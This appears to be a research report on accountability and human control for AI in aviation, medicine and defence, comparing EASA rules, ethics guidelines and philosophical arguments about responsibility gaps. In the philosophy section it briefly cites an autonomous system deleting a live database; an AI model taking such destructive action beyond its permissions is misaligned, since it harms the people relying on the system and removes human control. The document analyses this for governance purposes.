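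Under the draft, a developer could also qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower than normal if its system has a "net safety benefit", meaning that it makes operations safer overall. mefby reports that the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a set minimum, and that an EASA board would judge each case. The argument for the reduction is that excessive demands could keep a life-saving system out of use. But the benefit is still a forecast when the developer asks for the reduction. If the forecast is wrong, passengers would have a less thoroughly checked system without the expected safety gain.

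In mefby's summary, the person is still mainly responsible at Level 2B, while the system has full authority at Level 3. EASA advises authorities to ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but does not propose an answer in its conference paper.

### What binds aviation companies now

Most of EASA's work on AI is not yet general law. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, EASA cautioned that the objectives were not definitive guidance, but it allowed for their use in individual certification projects. EASA had already reported in its 2023 roadmap that it was applying its concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product with features that the existing rules do not cover well.

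*Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a consultation document from the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), cites certification specifications for small aeroplanes that did not deal adequately with explainability or ethics. EASA therefore needed further requirements, so a manufacturer that wants approval may have to meet ethical requirements that do not yet apply to the whole industry.

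EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out a four-stage plan for general rules. The agency first proposes a common framework and accompanying guidance. It then adapts the rules for the aviation domains identified in the AI Act, and finally the rules for other domains, such as aerodromes. The plan lists 17 sets of rules to amend, including those on pilots, air traffic controllers, drones and aircraft maintenance.

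EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It describes the proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each domain. The comment period for the first closed in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had yet to respond to the comments or publish the second proposal.

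Level 3 is furthest from binding rules because the first proposal does not cover it and the guidance that does was only a draft in 2026.

### The ethics-based assessment

EASA's framework would require an ethics-based assessment of an AI system as well as a safety assessment. David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, presented the idea in November 2025. In *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, he describes an assessment meant to identify risks the system introduces. The agency had already surveyed aviation professionals about their ethical concerns.

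One objective in Waller's presentation is to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, which can also affect safety. If speech recognition software in a control tower misunderstood pilots with certain accents, it would treat them unfairly and could give the controller the wrong altitude. Another objective is that a Level 2 system should have no socially unacceptable characteristics, which is much harder to define.

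The most unusual objective is that a Level 2 system must bear no risk of creating attachment, stimulating addictive behaviour or manipulating the user's behaviour. Attachment to a conflict detector seems unlikely, but it is easier to imagine with a cockpit assistant that talks to the same pilot for years. Wood's example of the soldier who ran under fire to retrieve a robot shows that attachment can endanger people.

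"No risk" is a very demanding standard and probably impossible to prove. It fits poorly with the rest of the framework, which assumes that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system and aims to limit the uncertainty. Manipulation also needs a clearer definition. In version B, no response by the end of the countdown counts as consent, which steers a busy controller towards accepting the heading. A regulator could reasonably see this default as manipulation, though a designer might call it convenient.

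A second presentation, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists eight ethics objectives from the guidance, including one on de-skilling, the loss of skills that people no longer practise. The first objective is to carry out the assessment, and the rest concern human attachment, personal data, unfair bias, societal impact, environmental impact and gaps in competence. Waller places over-reliance under the guidance on human factors.

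De-skilling matters because an override is only useful to someone who can do the job without the system. A controller who has let the detector resolve conflicts for five years may see that a heading is wrong but be slow to find a better one. An assessment before approval can only predict this loss of skill. Waller also lists duties for organisations to keep assessing the ethical aspects and to adapt their training, and dealing with the loss would depend mainly on those duties.

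None of the eight objectives is specifically about accountability. Issue 02 does have an annex of questions, which EASA adapted for aviation, on the expert group's seven requirements, including accountability. Answering them may help a developer learn which records to keep and whom to inform, but it would not settle who deserves blame after a collision.

### The pilots' position

Pilots' organisations want a stricter limit on what AI may do. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) set out their joint view in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, which doesn't bind regulators or manufacturers.

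Its main principle is that an AI system should present a pilot with options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and the confidence level for each. The pilot then chooses one, or none, and starts any action. Pilots must also be able to override any automation that uses an AI system's output. ECA and IFALPA want controllers and maintenance staff to have the power to audit, adjust and challenge that output.

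This rules out much of EASA's Level 2, where the system can act automatically as long as a person can override it. If the same rule applied to controllers, versions B and C would fail because the system starts the action. Version A might fail too if the detector offered a single heading, because the pilots' organisations are asking for a choice and a yes-or-no button gives the controller very little of one.

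ECA and IFALPA argue that as long as pilots and controllers remain accountable for the results of AI-assisted decisions, they need a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. This agrees with Porter and colleagues' view that a fair role must be achievable with the support available. The pilots' organisations also worry that when decisions are shared, a pilot who is unsure who is liable might choose the action that is easiest to defend afterwards instead of the safest one.

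ECA and IFALPA also oppose any special legal status for AI. They say its authority and liability should stay in line with those of any normal aircraft system, and that it should meet the same certification standards. They therefore consider "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can understand or trace, unsuitable for safety-related uses. They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what the system showed a person at a given moment. That would help establish accountability in version A, where much depends on whether the third aircraft was on the display.

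The principle is weakest when crews have little time to decide. Existing collision-avoidance equipment in airliners gives the crew one instruction, such as to climb, and crews train to follow it at once because comparing options would take too long. That equipment follows explicit rules and does not learn, but crews would have no more time if an AI system did the job. A ban on fixed outcomes could also rule out a system that lands the aircraft when the pilot is unconscious. ECA and IFALPA make a good case for decisions that crews have time to consider, but their principle needs an exception for emergencies in which no pilot can choose.

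ECA and IFALPA also go further than EASA on the rights of the people whose work trains the systems. Pilots agree to have flight data recorded for safety monitoring, and both organisations object to companies reusing it to build products without collective consent and compensation. The safety argument is that crews who fear misuse may stop supporting the monitoring programmes.

### Principles for medicine

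The World Health Organization (WHO) issued *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* in June 2021. Its six principles are to protect human autonomy; promote well-being, safety and the public interest; ensure transparency and explainability; foster responsibility and accountability; ensure inclusiveness and equity; and promote AI that is responsive and sustainable. The guidance does not bind governments, developers or hospitals.

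Under the first principle, people should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. This is simple enough to apply to a program that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor, but it is less clear how it applies to an automated insulin pump, which adjusts doses throughout the day without the patient approving each one. The patient still has control in a broad sense, since they set the target and can suspend the pump. If the principle required approval for every dose, the pump would lose most of its benefit.

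The WHO also addresses the difficulty of dividing responsibility among many people. It recommends a "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians help to evaluate a system during its development and use. It also suggests that everyone involved in developing and deploying the system could share responsibility without proof of individual fault, so that nobody can shift it to someone else. This could help an injured patient whose doctor did nothing wrong. It is less convincing as a way of assigning blame, because it would blame even a programmer who could not have foreseen the harm.

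*Adopting and expanding ethical principles for generative artificial intelligence from military to healthcare* (Oniani and colleagues, 2023) borrows from the armed forces. It compares defence principles with the needs of medicine and proposes nine principles under the name GREAT PLEA: governability, reliability, equity, accountability, traceability, privacy, lawfulness, empathy and autonomy. The proposal is academic and has no legal force.

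Governability is the principle most relevant to a system that acts alone. The military version requires that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. In a hospital, switching a system off is not always safe. If software that adjusts a patient's ventilator is stopped, someone has to take over the breathing support. Governability in medicine therefore requires a trained person and a working alternative as well as an off switch.

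### Principles for armed forces

The US Department of Defense adopted its five principles in February 2020. NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in October 2021, and the UK Ministry of Defence published five in *Ambitious, safe, responsible* in June 2022.

| Issued by | Principles | Force | Systems that act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 2020 | Responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, governable | Department policy | People must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour |
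| NATO, 2021 | Lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; bias mitigation | Political commitment by the allies | Similar to the US principle of governability |
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | Human-centricity; responsibility; understanding; bias and harm mitigation; reliability | Ministry policy, with a directive to staff in 2024 | People must have defined means of control throughout the system's life |

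All three leave room for autonomous weapons. The British ministry opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This involvement can take place at different points in the weapon's life, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack. A commander might instead decide where a weapon may operate, for how long and against which kinds of target.

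The US Department of Defense has a more specific rule in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not fix a level, and officials have long said that the phrase does not require manual control of the weapon.

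A commander could therefore exercise the judgement hours before the weapon fires. Whether that is enough depends on how much can change in the meantime. An empty stretch of sea may still be empty an hour later, but civilians could enter a street within minutes, and even a careful judgement would then be out of date when the weapon attacked.

The directive compensates for this partly through review. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces use them. Some types are exempt, including certain systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if the military need is urgent. Because of these reviews, identifiable officials can be asked why they approved a weapon, which is more definite accountability than the five principles provide by themselves.

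The directive also requires the use of AI in such weapons to be consistent with the five principles, which makes them binding within the department. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for what the government now also calls the Department of War. It called for models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military applications, and for contracts that permit "any lawful use". The strategy did not repeal the five principles or the directive, but it made lawfulness the main test for what a supplier must allow.

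The five principles require some things that the law does not. Traceability, for instance, calls for auditable methods and data sources, but the law of war does not expressly require engineers to keep such records for a model. A supplier working under an "any lawful use" contract would have little power to insist on these records, so it would be up to the department to enforce its own principles.

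States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, which are not legally binding. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines.

States later asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Many states favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and restricting the rest. The experts' drafts included a requirement for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is as flexible as the American and British wording.

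The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text that nearly all the others support. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions and Russia among those voting against. The resolution set up further consultations but did not restrict any weapon. Even a new protocol to the convention would bind only the states that consented to it, so those most determined to build autonomous weapons could stay out.

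## What the proposals have in common and where they conflict

All the main proposals refer to accountability, transparency, human control and safety, but few specify who is morally responsible when a system causes harm. The table below compares thirteen texts that set out several principles or duties. It leaves out the guiding principles on autonomous weapons, which are addressed to states, and works that argue mainly for one idea, such as Cañas's on shared responsibility.

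R (required) means the text includes the principle among its own principles, objectives or duties, or asks somebody to take a specific step towards it. M (mentioned) means the principle appears only as background, as a benefit or as part of another principle. A dash means it is absent from the main principles and demands, although a long document may touch on it elsewhere. "Skill and wellbeing" refers to the people who work with the system. In the last column, R means the text names who is responsible, and M means it raises the matter without naming anyone in particular. The marks do not show whether a principle is legally binding.

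| Text | Accountability | Transparency | Human control | Reliability and safety | Fairness | Privacy | Skill and wellbeing | Moral responsibility assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | R | R | R | R | R | R | – | M |
| Ang and colleagues | M | R | R | R | R | – | R | – |
| Pflanzer and colleagues | R | M | M | M | M | M | – | M |
| Lyons and colleagues | M | R | M | R | – | – | R | M |
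| Wood | M | R | R | R | – | – | R | R |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | R | R | R | R | R | M | R | – |
| EASA's AI guidance | M | R | R | R | R | R | R | M |
| ECA and IFALPA | R | R | R | R | – | R | – | M |
| WHO | R | R | R | R | R | M | M | R |
| GREAT PLEA | R | R | R | R | R | R | – | M |
| US Department of Defense | R | R | R | R | R | – | – | M |
| NATO | R | R | R | R | R | – | – | M |
| UK Ministry of Defence | R | R | R | R | R | – | M | M |

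Transparency and safety are requirements in twelve of the thirteen texts, human control in eleven, and accountability and fairness in nine. Only five require anything for the skill or wellbeing of the people in the team, and only four require privacy. Some marks are a matter of judgement. Pflanzer and colleagues list principles from earlier writing and then build a score that makes little use of them, so a more generous reader could change five of their Ms to Rs.

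Only Wood and the WHO say who bears moral responsibility, and their answers are nearly opposite. Wood assigns it to the handler, while the WHO suggests that everyone who develops and deploys a system could share it. The other texts mostly say that humans must remain responsible, which rules out the machine but does not help in choosing among a controller, an employer and a manufacturer.

### Earlier counts of AI guidelines

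Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found a similar pattern in 84 general AI guidelines. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each. Privacy appeared in 47, and freedom and autonomy in 34. No principle appeared in all of them, and the documents rarely defined responsibility or accountability.

Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 prominent documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). All of them included fairness, while 97% included accountability, 97% privacy, 94% transparency and only 69% human control of technology. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022). Of these, 98% contained guidance without legal force, and only 2% offered practical tools for carrying out the principles.

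*Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, an undated preprint, puts transparency at 82.5%, reliability at 78% and fairness at 75.5%. It also covers 200 documents and 17 principles and has the same figure for reliability, so it probably analyses the same collection and should not count as independent confirmation.

The proposals for safety-critical work include human control more often than general guidelines do, and privacy less often. This is probably because general guidelines also cover products such as online advertising, which use personal data and have no operator who could stop them, while a cockpit or an operating theatre already has somebody in charge. These comparisons are rough because each study defined its categories differently. Jobin and colleagues, for example, had no separate category for human control.

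More recent counts show that a principle can get attention and still have few measures for checking it. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) examined 791 measures for evaluating the ethics of AI. About 90% dealt with fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, while responsibility, autonomy and five other principles shared the remaining 10%. Developers therefore have few ways to measure whether anyone can answer for a decision.

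How often a text mentions a principle is an even poorer guide to what the text requires. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) counted mentions of principles in the EU's AI Act and ethics guidelines, and found 127 for transparency, 98 for accountability and 64 for human oversight. Oversight had the fewest mentions of the three, yet the Act has a whole article on it, with specific duties for the provider.

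*A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (2026) also describes agreement on principles and vagueness about how to apply them. It quotes a member of the European expert group who called the group's own guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague". EASA took its seven requirements from those guidelines, which helps explain why it then had to write more detailed objectives.

### What is specific to teams

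General guidelines mostly concern a system's effects on customers, citizens or society, while proposals for teams also cover how the members work together. These proposals call for joint training, a shared understanding of the task and a division of work that suits people's workload. EASA adds protection against emotional attachment.

Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, describe how some of these factors may affect each other. In their model, good leadership and a diverse team improve members' shared picture of the task and of each other's roles. This reduces misunderstandings and makes behaviour easier to predict, which increases trust. The model is about performance, but trust also matters ethically, because a controller who has worked smoothly with the conflict detector for months may trust it enough to stop checking. Only a few of the general guidelines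 that Jobin and colleagues studied warned that trust could reduce scrutiny.

Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, argues that technical features alone cannot make an AI system transparent to a team, so people and the organisation must help to explain it. For example, a supervisor might need to tell controllers that engineers updated the detector overnight. Herrmann also wants team members to be able to see which of their colleagues' contributions came from AI. At a change of shift, the incoming controller would then know which headings the previous controller had chosen and which the detector had sent.

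Herrmann also proposes ways to intervene without stopping the whole process. A controller could take back one aircraft and leave the detector in charge of the others, which is more practical in heavy traffic than a single off switch. He drew these ideas from 18 papers on human-centred AI and from older principles for workplace technology, so teams in safety-critical work still need to test them.

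### One word, several demands

Organisations that promise transparency can mean different things by it. Jobin and colleagues found guidelines that called for disclosing source code, the use of data, a system's limits or even the investments behind it. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Corrêa and colleagues compare two superficially similar definitions. One includes audits and people's right to know. The other lets people look "under the hood" and receive explanations suited to their role, but includes neither audits nor rights.

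In safety-critical work, it also matters who receives the information and when. A controller needs a short reason for a heading while there is still time to reject it. After a collision, an investigator needs a full record of what the system received, calculated and displayed. The public needs to know beforehand that a machine sends instructions to aircraft and how often it makes mistakes.

The US principle of traceability mainly helps engineers and investigators. The pilots' organisations want information for the crew during the flight as well as a record for investigators. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the US principle with excellent logs even if the controller saw only a heading and a countdown. A clear display that leaves no record, however, is useless to an investigator.

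Who is held accountable varies even more. In the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues studied, it could be developers, designers, institutions or a whole industry. Corrêa and colleagues found documents that held users, and even algorithms "themselves", accountable.

Some definitions of accountability require only an explanation, which is one source of confusion. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who describes accountability as the need to explain and justify one's decisions to partners, users and others. She assigns responsibility, which she treats separately, to developers and organisations. A conflict detector could meet her definition by giving good reasons for its headings, but, like the car in Cañas's example, it could not face consequences.

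The proposals also differ on whether the duty falls on a person or an organisation. The pilots' organisations start from the fact that pilots and controllers have to answer for the results. The AI Act places its duties on the provider and on the organisation that uses the system. In a control centre subject to both views, the employer could blame the controller for accepting a bad heading, while the controller could blame the employer for the countdown. Both might be right, so a useful accountability principle would specify what each has to explain.

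Another difference is when people are involved. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined the instructions that software developers write for coding agents, AI systems that write and change programs. The rules on accountability mainly involved people before the agent acted, for example by requiring their approval before it saved a change to the project. Far fewer rules gave people a role afterwards. If accountability depends on prior approval, little of it remains once the system can act without approval. Safety-critical teams could share this weakness, although faulty code is often easier to undo than a collision.

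### When explanations misplace blame

Most proposals treat transparency as a way to support accountability. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations can also undermine accountability. The paper focuses on post-hoc explanations, which a system gives after a decision and which may not reflect how the system reached it. Such an explanation might name the most important input or describe a change that would have led to a different result.

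They argue that when people blame someone, they respond partly to that person's reasons for acting. A system that offers reasons can therefore look like an agent that meant to do what it did. People may also see it as more capable, and so think it deserves more blame. The company that built it may then seem less responsible.

Explanations can also shift blame to the people a decision affects, whom Lima and colleagues call "patients" even outside medicine. Suppose a bank's system refuses an applicant a loan and lists too little collateral as the reason. The explanation makes her seem to understand the system and to have some control over the next decision, even though it doesn't help her get more collateral or give her a say in how the system works. Designers can exploit this false impression because they choose what the explanation includes.

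The argument needs some adjustment for the air traffic example. Passengers are at risk, but they never see the explanation for a heading, so nobody would think they controlled the heading. The controller is a user, and Lima and colleagues discuss users only briefly, noting that they may absorb the designers' responsibility because users are closest to the harmful decision. Elish calls an operator in this position a moral crumple zone, meaning someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

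In Version B, an explanation could contribute to this. Suppose the detector displays a heading with the reason "aircraft converging" and a confidence level of 92%, and the controller has four seconds to object. After a collision, the manufacturer can say that the controller saw the reason and accepted the heading. The explanation makes the controller's silence look like informed agreement, although four seconds was too little time to check anything.

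Lima and colleagues support their case with philosophy and earlier experiments, but they did not test it themselves. Some of the studies they cite found that people blame harmful systems whether or not the systems explain their decisions, which does not show that explanations increase the blame. They also consider the objection that courts could ignore public opinion and hold developers liable. They answer that a law at odds with people's sense of blame could slow the adoption of useful systems. Slower adoption is a concern for lawmakers, but it would not make the public's judgement correct.

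An explanation gives the controller knowledge at most, while Porter and colleagues' conditions for blame also include a real choice. An investigator should therefore ask when the explanation appeared, whether it was accurate, and whether the controller had the time and authority to reject the heading. Removing the explanation would not protect the controller, who would still be closest to the accident and would be less likely to notice a mistake.

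Lima and colleagues also want to keep explanations. They prefer interpretable models, whose workings people can follow directly, and want developers to test explanations with the people who will receive them. They suggest that a system explaining a decision could state that it is not an agent. They also want organisations to record the human choices behind a system from the time they commission it, and legislators to define everyone's duties in advance.

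The records would be the most useful of these measures in version B, since they would show who chose a four-second countdown and why. A statement that the detector is not an agent could make matters worse for the controller, because people who might otherwise blame the machine could blame the nearest person instead.

### Control, speed and privacy

Human control can conflict with safety when a decision is urgent. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend keeping a person in the loop when a system's decisions could have a significant impact. They would accept human monitoring alone only if the risk is low. This would rule out version B, which EASA could accept as Level 2 if the countdown is long enough.

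Kandikatla and Radeljić concede that human review can delay urgent decisions, for instance in a medical emergency. Their worked examples are bank loans, predictions of students' performance and patient scheduling, where a delay is rarely fatal. When two aircraft are seconds apart, waiting for approval may be more dangerous than letting the system act. Their rule makes more sense if the level of risk includes the risk of waiting.

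Choice can also conflict with accuracy. Herrmann observes that some guidelines call for a system to offer several different results, while others call for the correct one. The pilots' organisations ask for options, but if the detector has found one good heading, adding two worse ones gives the controller more to read and a chance to pick a worse one. Options are more useful for choosing a diversion airport, when the crew has time and may have information that the system lacks.

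Accountability requires records, and records can intrude on privacy. To judge a controller's silence in version B, an investigator might want screen and voice recordings and data on where the controller was looking. An employer could use the same records to monitor staff. Letting only accident investigators see the records would reduce the conflict, but then the employer could not use them to learn from near misses. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines did not agree on which principle should take priority when two conflict.

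### The principles in versions A, B and C

The table below applies the shared principles to the three versions of the conflict detector. It omits fairness and privacy because their requirements hardly change between versions.

| Principle | Version A: the controller decides | Version B: the system acts unless the controller objects | Version C: the system acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The controller explains the decision; the employer and manufacturer explain the system | The employer also explains the length of the countdown | The employer and manufacturer explain the heading |
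| Transparency | Show the reason before the controller decides, and record it | Show the reason early enough for an objection, and record when it appeared | Tell the controller at once, and record everything an investigator would need |
| Human control | Let the controller change or reject the heading | Provide enough time to object, and pause the countdown if the controller is busy | Limit when the system may act, and provide an override in case there is time to use it |
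| Reliability and safety | Test the quality of the proposals | Also test what happens when nobody responds | Test the system without relying on the controller to catch its errors |
| Skill and wellbeing | Let controllers practise solving conflicts unaided | Also limit the number of countdowns one person must handle | Train controllers to take over when the system fails |
| Moral responsibility | Examine what the controller knew and could do | Examine also who set the countdown | No one is responsible by virtue of the principle alone |

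In version C, the principle of reliability and safety is the clearest guide, and it sets a higher standard than in version A. The manufacturer could hope that a careful controller would reject some bad headings in version A, but in version C the aircraft may already be turning when the controller learns of the mistake, so the system has to be safe enough without that check.

In version C, accountability is still a useful principle if it applies to organisations. The employer and manufacturer can decide before the system goes into service who will answer for its headings, and they can keep the necessary records. Applying accountability only to the person on duty doesn't help, because the controller did not choose the heading and cannot explain it. Transparency to an investigator also remains useful, but transparency to the controller helps only if there is enough time left to correct the aircraft's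 course.

The requirements of human control depend on how it is defined. If a person must approve each heading, the only way to comply is not to build version C, because nobody in the control room can meet that requirement once the system is in service. If human control includes decisions made in advance, the employer can restrict the detector to certain airspace, forbid it to act in severe storms and give a supervisor the power to switch it off. Those limits are valuable, but they control the conditions in which the system acts, not the particular heading.

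In version C, the principle that humans remain morally responsible does not specify any action. Organisations can build an override or keep a log, but they cannot make someone a fitting target of blame by declaring it in a document. Whether blame is fitting depends on what the person could foresee and do. If the controller lacked the preparation and authority that Wood's approach requires, naming them as the handler would create a moral crumple zone.

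## Philosophical arguments about who is responsible when the system decides

Whether anybody deserves blame after a collision in version C depends on what blame requires. Philosophers have debated this since Matthias (2004) claimed in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could justly be blamed. Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots*. Much of the later work responds to one or both papers.

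### The responsibility-gap argument

Put together, the two papers contain an argument with five premises:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The operator of a learning system lacks that control and foresight for some of its particular acts.
3. The people who made the system lack them too.
4. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
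5. Some of the harms that result nevertheless call for blame.

Matthias and Sparrow both conclude that some harms warrant blame even though nobody deserves it. Matthias concentrates on the people involved, while Sparrow also explains why the machine cannot be blamed in their place.

Matthias begins with machines that do not learn. The operating manual describes what such a machine will do, which gives the operator control over it, and anyone who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a NASA technician is steering a Mars vehicle by radio, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole in a sandstorm, Matthias would not blame the technician, and society bears the cost.

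He then imagines a vehicle that learns by storing an image of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross. It uses these records to choose a route. If this vehicle falls into a hole, no command from the technician caused the fall. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, because the vehicle relied on experience it gained on Mars.

Developers have less control over a system that learns than over conventional software, and less still if it keeps learning in use. A programmer of conventional software writes every instruction and can find and correct any mistake. In a neural network, the knowledge lies in numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so developers have to infer from tests what the network has learned. Some systems also keep learning by trial and error in use, so the test results go out of date. Matthias gives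 the example of lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. Such a system has to make mistakes to improve, so an error no longer proves that somebody designed it badly.

Supervision cannot always restore control either, because a machine may have better information than its supervisor or work too fast for the supervisor to follow. Matthias discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist. An expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but the system is needed only where no expert is available.

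The argument applies better to a conflict detector that keeps learning in service than to one whose weights the manufacturer fixed before delivery, because engineers can test a fixed version for years. In both cases, however, the manufacturer may know roughly how often the detector will send a dangerous heading, but not when. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that the machine will not err. But an employer who installs the detector knowing its error rate has foreseen that kind of harm. Much of the later debate is about whether this is enough for blame, or whether the employer would have to foresee the particular heading.

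### Sparrow's robot war crime

Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. If its programmers warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, the buyers accepted the risk. More importantly, the programmers could not control or predict what it would do after learning from experience. Sparrow compares them to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

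The commander is a more plausible candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, and Sparrow thinks the same can apply to existing autonomous weapons. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks it is unfair to hold the commander responsible for the choice.

The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that blame makes sense only if punishment is possible, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. The machine's suffering would have to be real enough for people to feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. But such a machine would deserve the same concern as a human soldier, so sending it into battle in a soldier's place would still endanger someone whose suffering matters.

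Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not mature enough to answer for what they do. Wood rejected this analogy as a guide for soldiers, but Sparrow uses it to show that something can make choices without anyone being fully responsible for them.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He thinks a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death, because enemies and their relatives are owed that much respect. Requiring a person to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects the speed of battle and the vulnerability of radio links to push armies to drop the requirement. Matthias, by contrast, thinks society cannot do without learning machines.

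His robot has something like beliefs and desires of its own, which makes the comparison with grown-up children seem natural. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that the word "autonomous" encourages this mistake. Engineers use it for a system that operates without a prompt at each step, while in Kant's philosophy it describes a rational being who acts on principles it has reflected on and endorsed. When a system deletes a live database, Medsker and Virmani trace the act to the people who set its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

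This weakens Sparrow's comparison with parents but not the rest of the argument, because those people may still have been unable to foresee the act.

### Whether people keep enough control

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) rejects premises 2 and 3 as excuses for most current systems. He points out that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone, because a person who uses a device they know to be dangerous and random can be responsible for the harm it does. He thinks a responsibility gap could arise only if the system acted independently of people.

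Nyholm distinguishes several kinds of agency. A simple agent pursues a goal in response to its surroundings. A more advanced one also follows rules, sometimes under an authority that can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism and either defend its conduct or change it. A self-driving car follows traffic rules under human authority but cannot discuss its reasons, so it is not a responsible agent.

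The car is also pursuing a goal that somebody else set. Nyholm compares the car to a small child who rakes leaves on a parent's instructions while the parent watches. The child does most of the work, but the two are acting together under the parent's direction. If a child helps rob a bank under an adult's direction, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun. By the same reasoning, the people who initiate, supervise and manage a robot's work are responsible for what it does.

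Nyholm identifies those people by asking who supervises the system, who can start, stop or take over from it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who broadly understands how it works. In version C, the controller is best placed to observe the aircraft, the employer can withdraw the detector from service, and the manufacturer understands it best. The employer and the manufacturer set the preferences that the detector follows. The answers therefore point to three different parties, and Nyholm does not say how to weigh them.

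De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, argues that worries about gaps remain justified when several people are involved but are not obviously collaborating. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that people supervise current systems but denies that this makes the systems their collaborators. This objection matters less for version C, because an employer who used the detector as an instrument would be at least as responsible as one who collaborated with it.

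A more serious difficulty is that control over a system differs from control over a particular act. Nyholm accepts that real gaps in responsibility could arise if people lost control of a robot and could not stop it. In version C, people can lose control in this way for a minute at a time. The employer can switch the detector off the next morning, but that is too late to prevent the aircraft from colliding.

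Porter, in a doctoral thesis, deals with this by tracing responsibility back to the people who decided to delegate, even though they later lacked control and knowledge. They deserve blame if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk they imposed on others. In version C, an investigator would therefore ask why the employer let the detector send headings on its own. The risk may have been justified if the reason was to prevent collisions that controllers were too slow to stop, but the employer would have a much weaker defence if it only wanted to save on salaries.

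This is the most useful reply for safety-critical work because it focuses on a decision that somebody had time to think about. But it doesn't rule out every responsibility gap. If delegating was well justified and careful people missed the fault, the thesis gives no reason to blame them for the collision.

### Responsibility without control or foresight

Another reply rejects premise 1 for some kinds of responsibility. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that a harm caused by AI has too many responsible people, not too few. He uses "responsible" to mean answerable, which means that a person can be asked to give reasons for what they did, and the people they harmed may have a right to an answer.

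Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Neither condition requires fault. His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined a careful lorry driver running over a child through bad luck. All drivers have an obligation to guard against accidents, so this one owes the parents an answer, which may be only that he did his best and could not have prevented it.

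To defend this, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If someone fails to do what they had reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver cannot undo the child's death, but he can explain himself and acknowledge the loss. If he called it bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would add disrespect to the harm. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases rather than as a proof.

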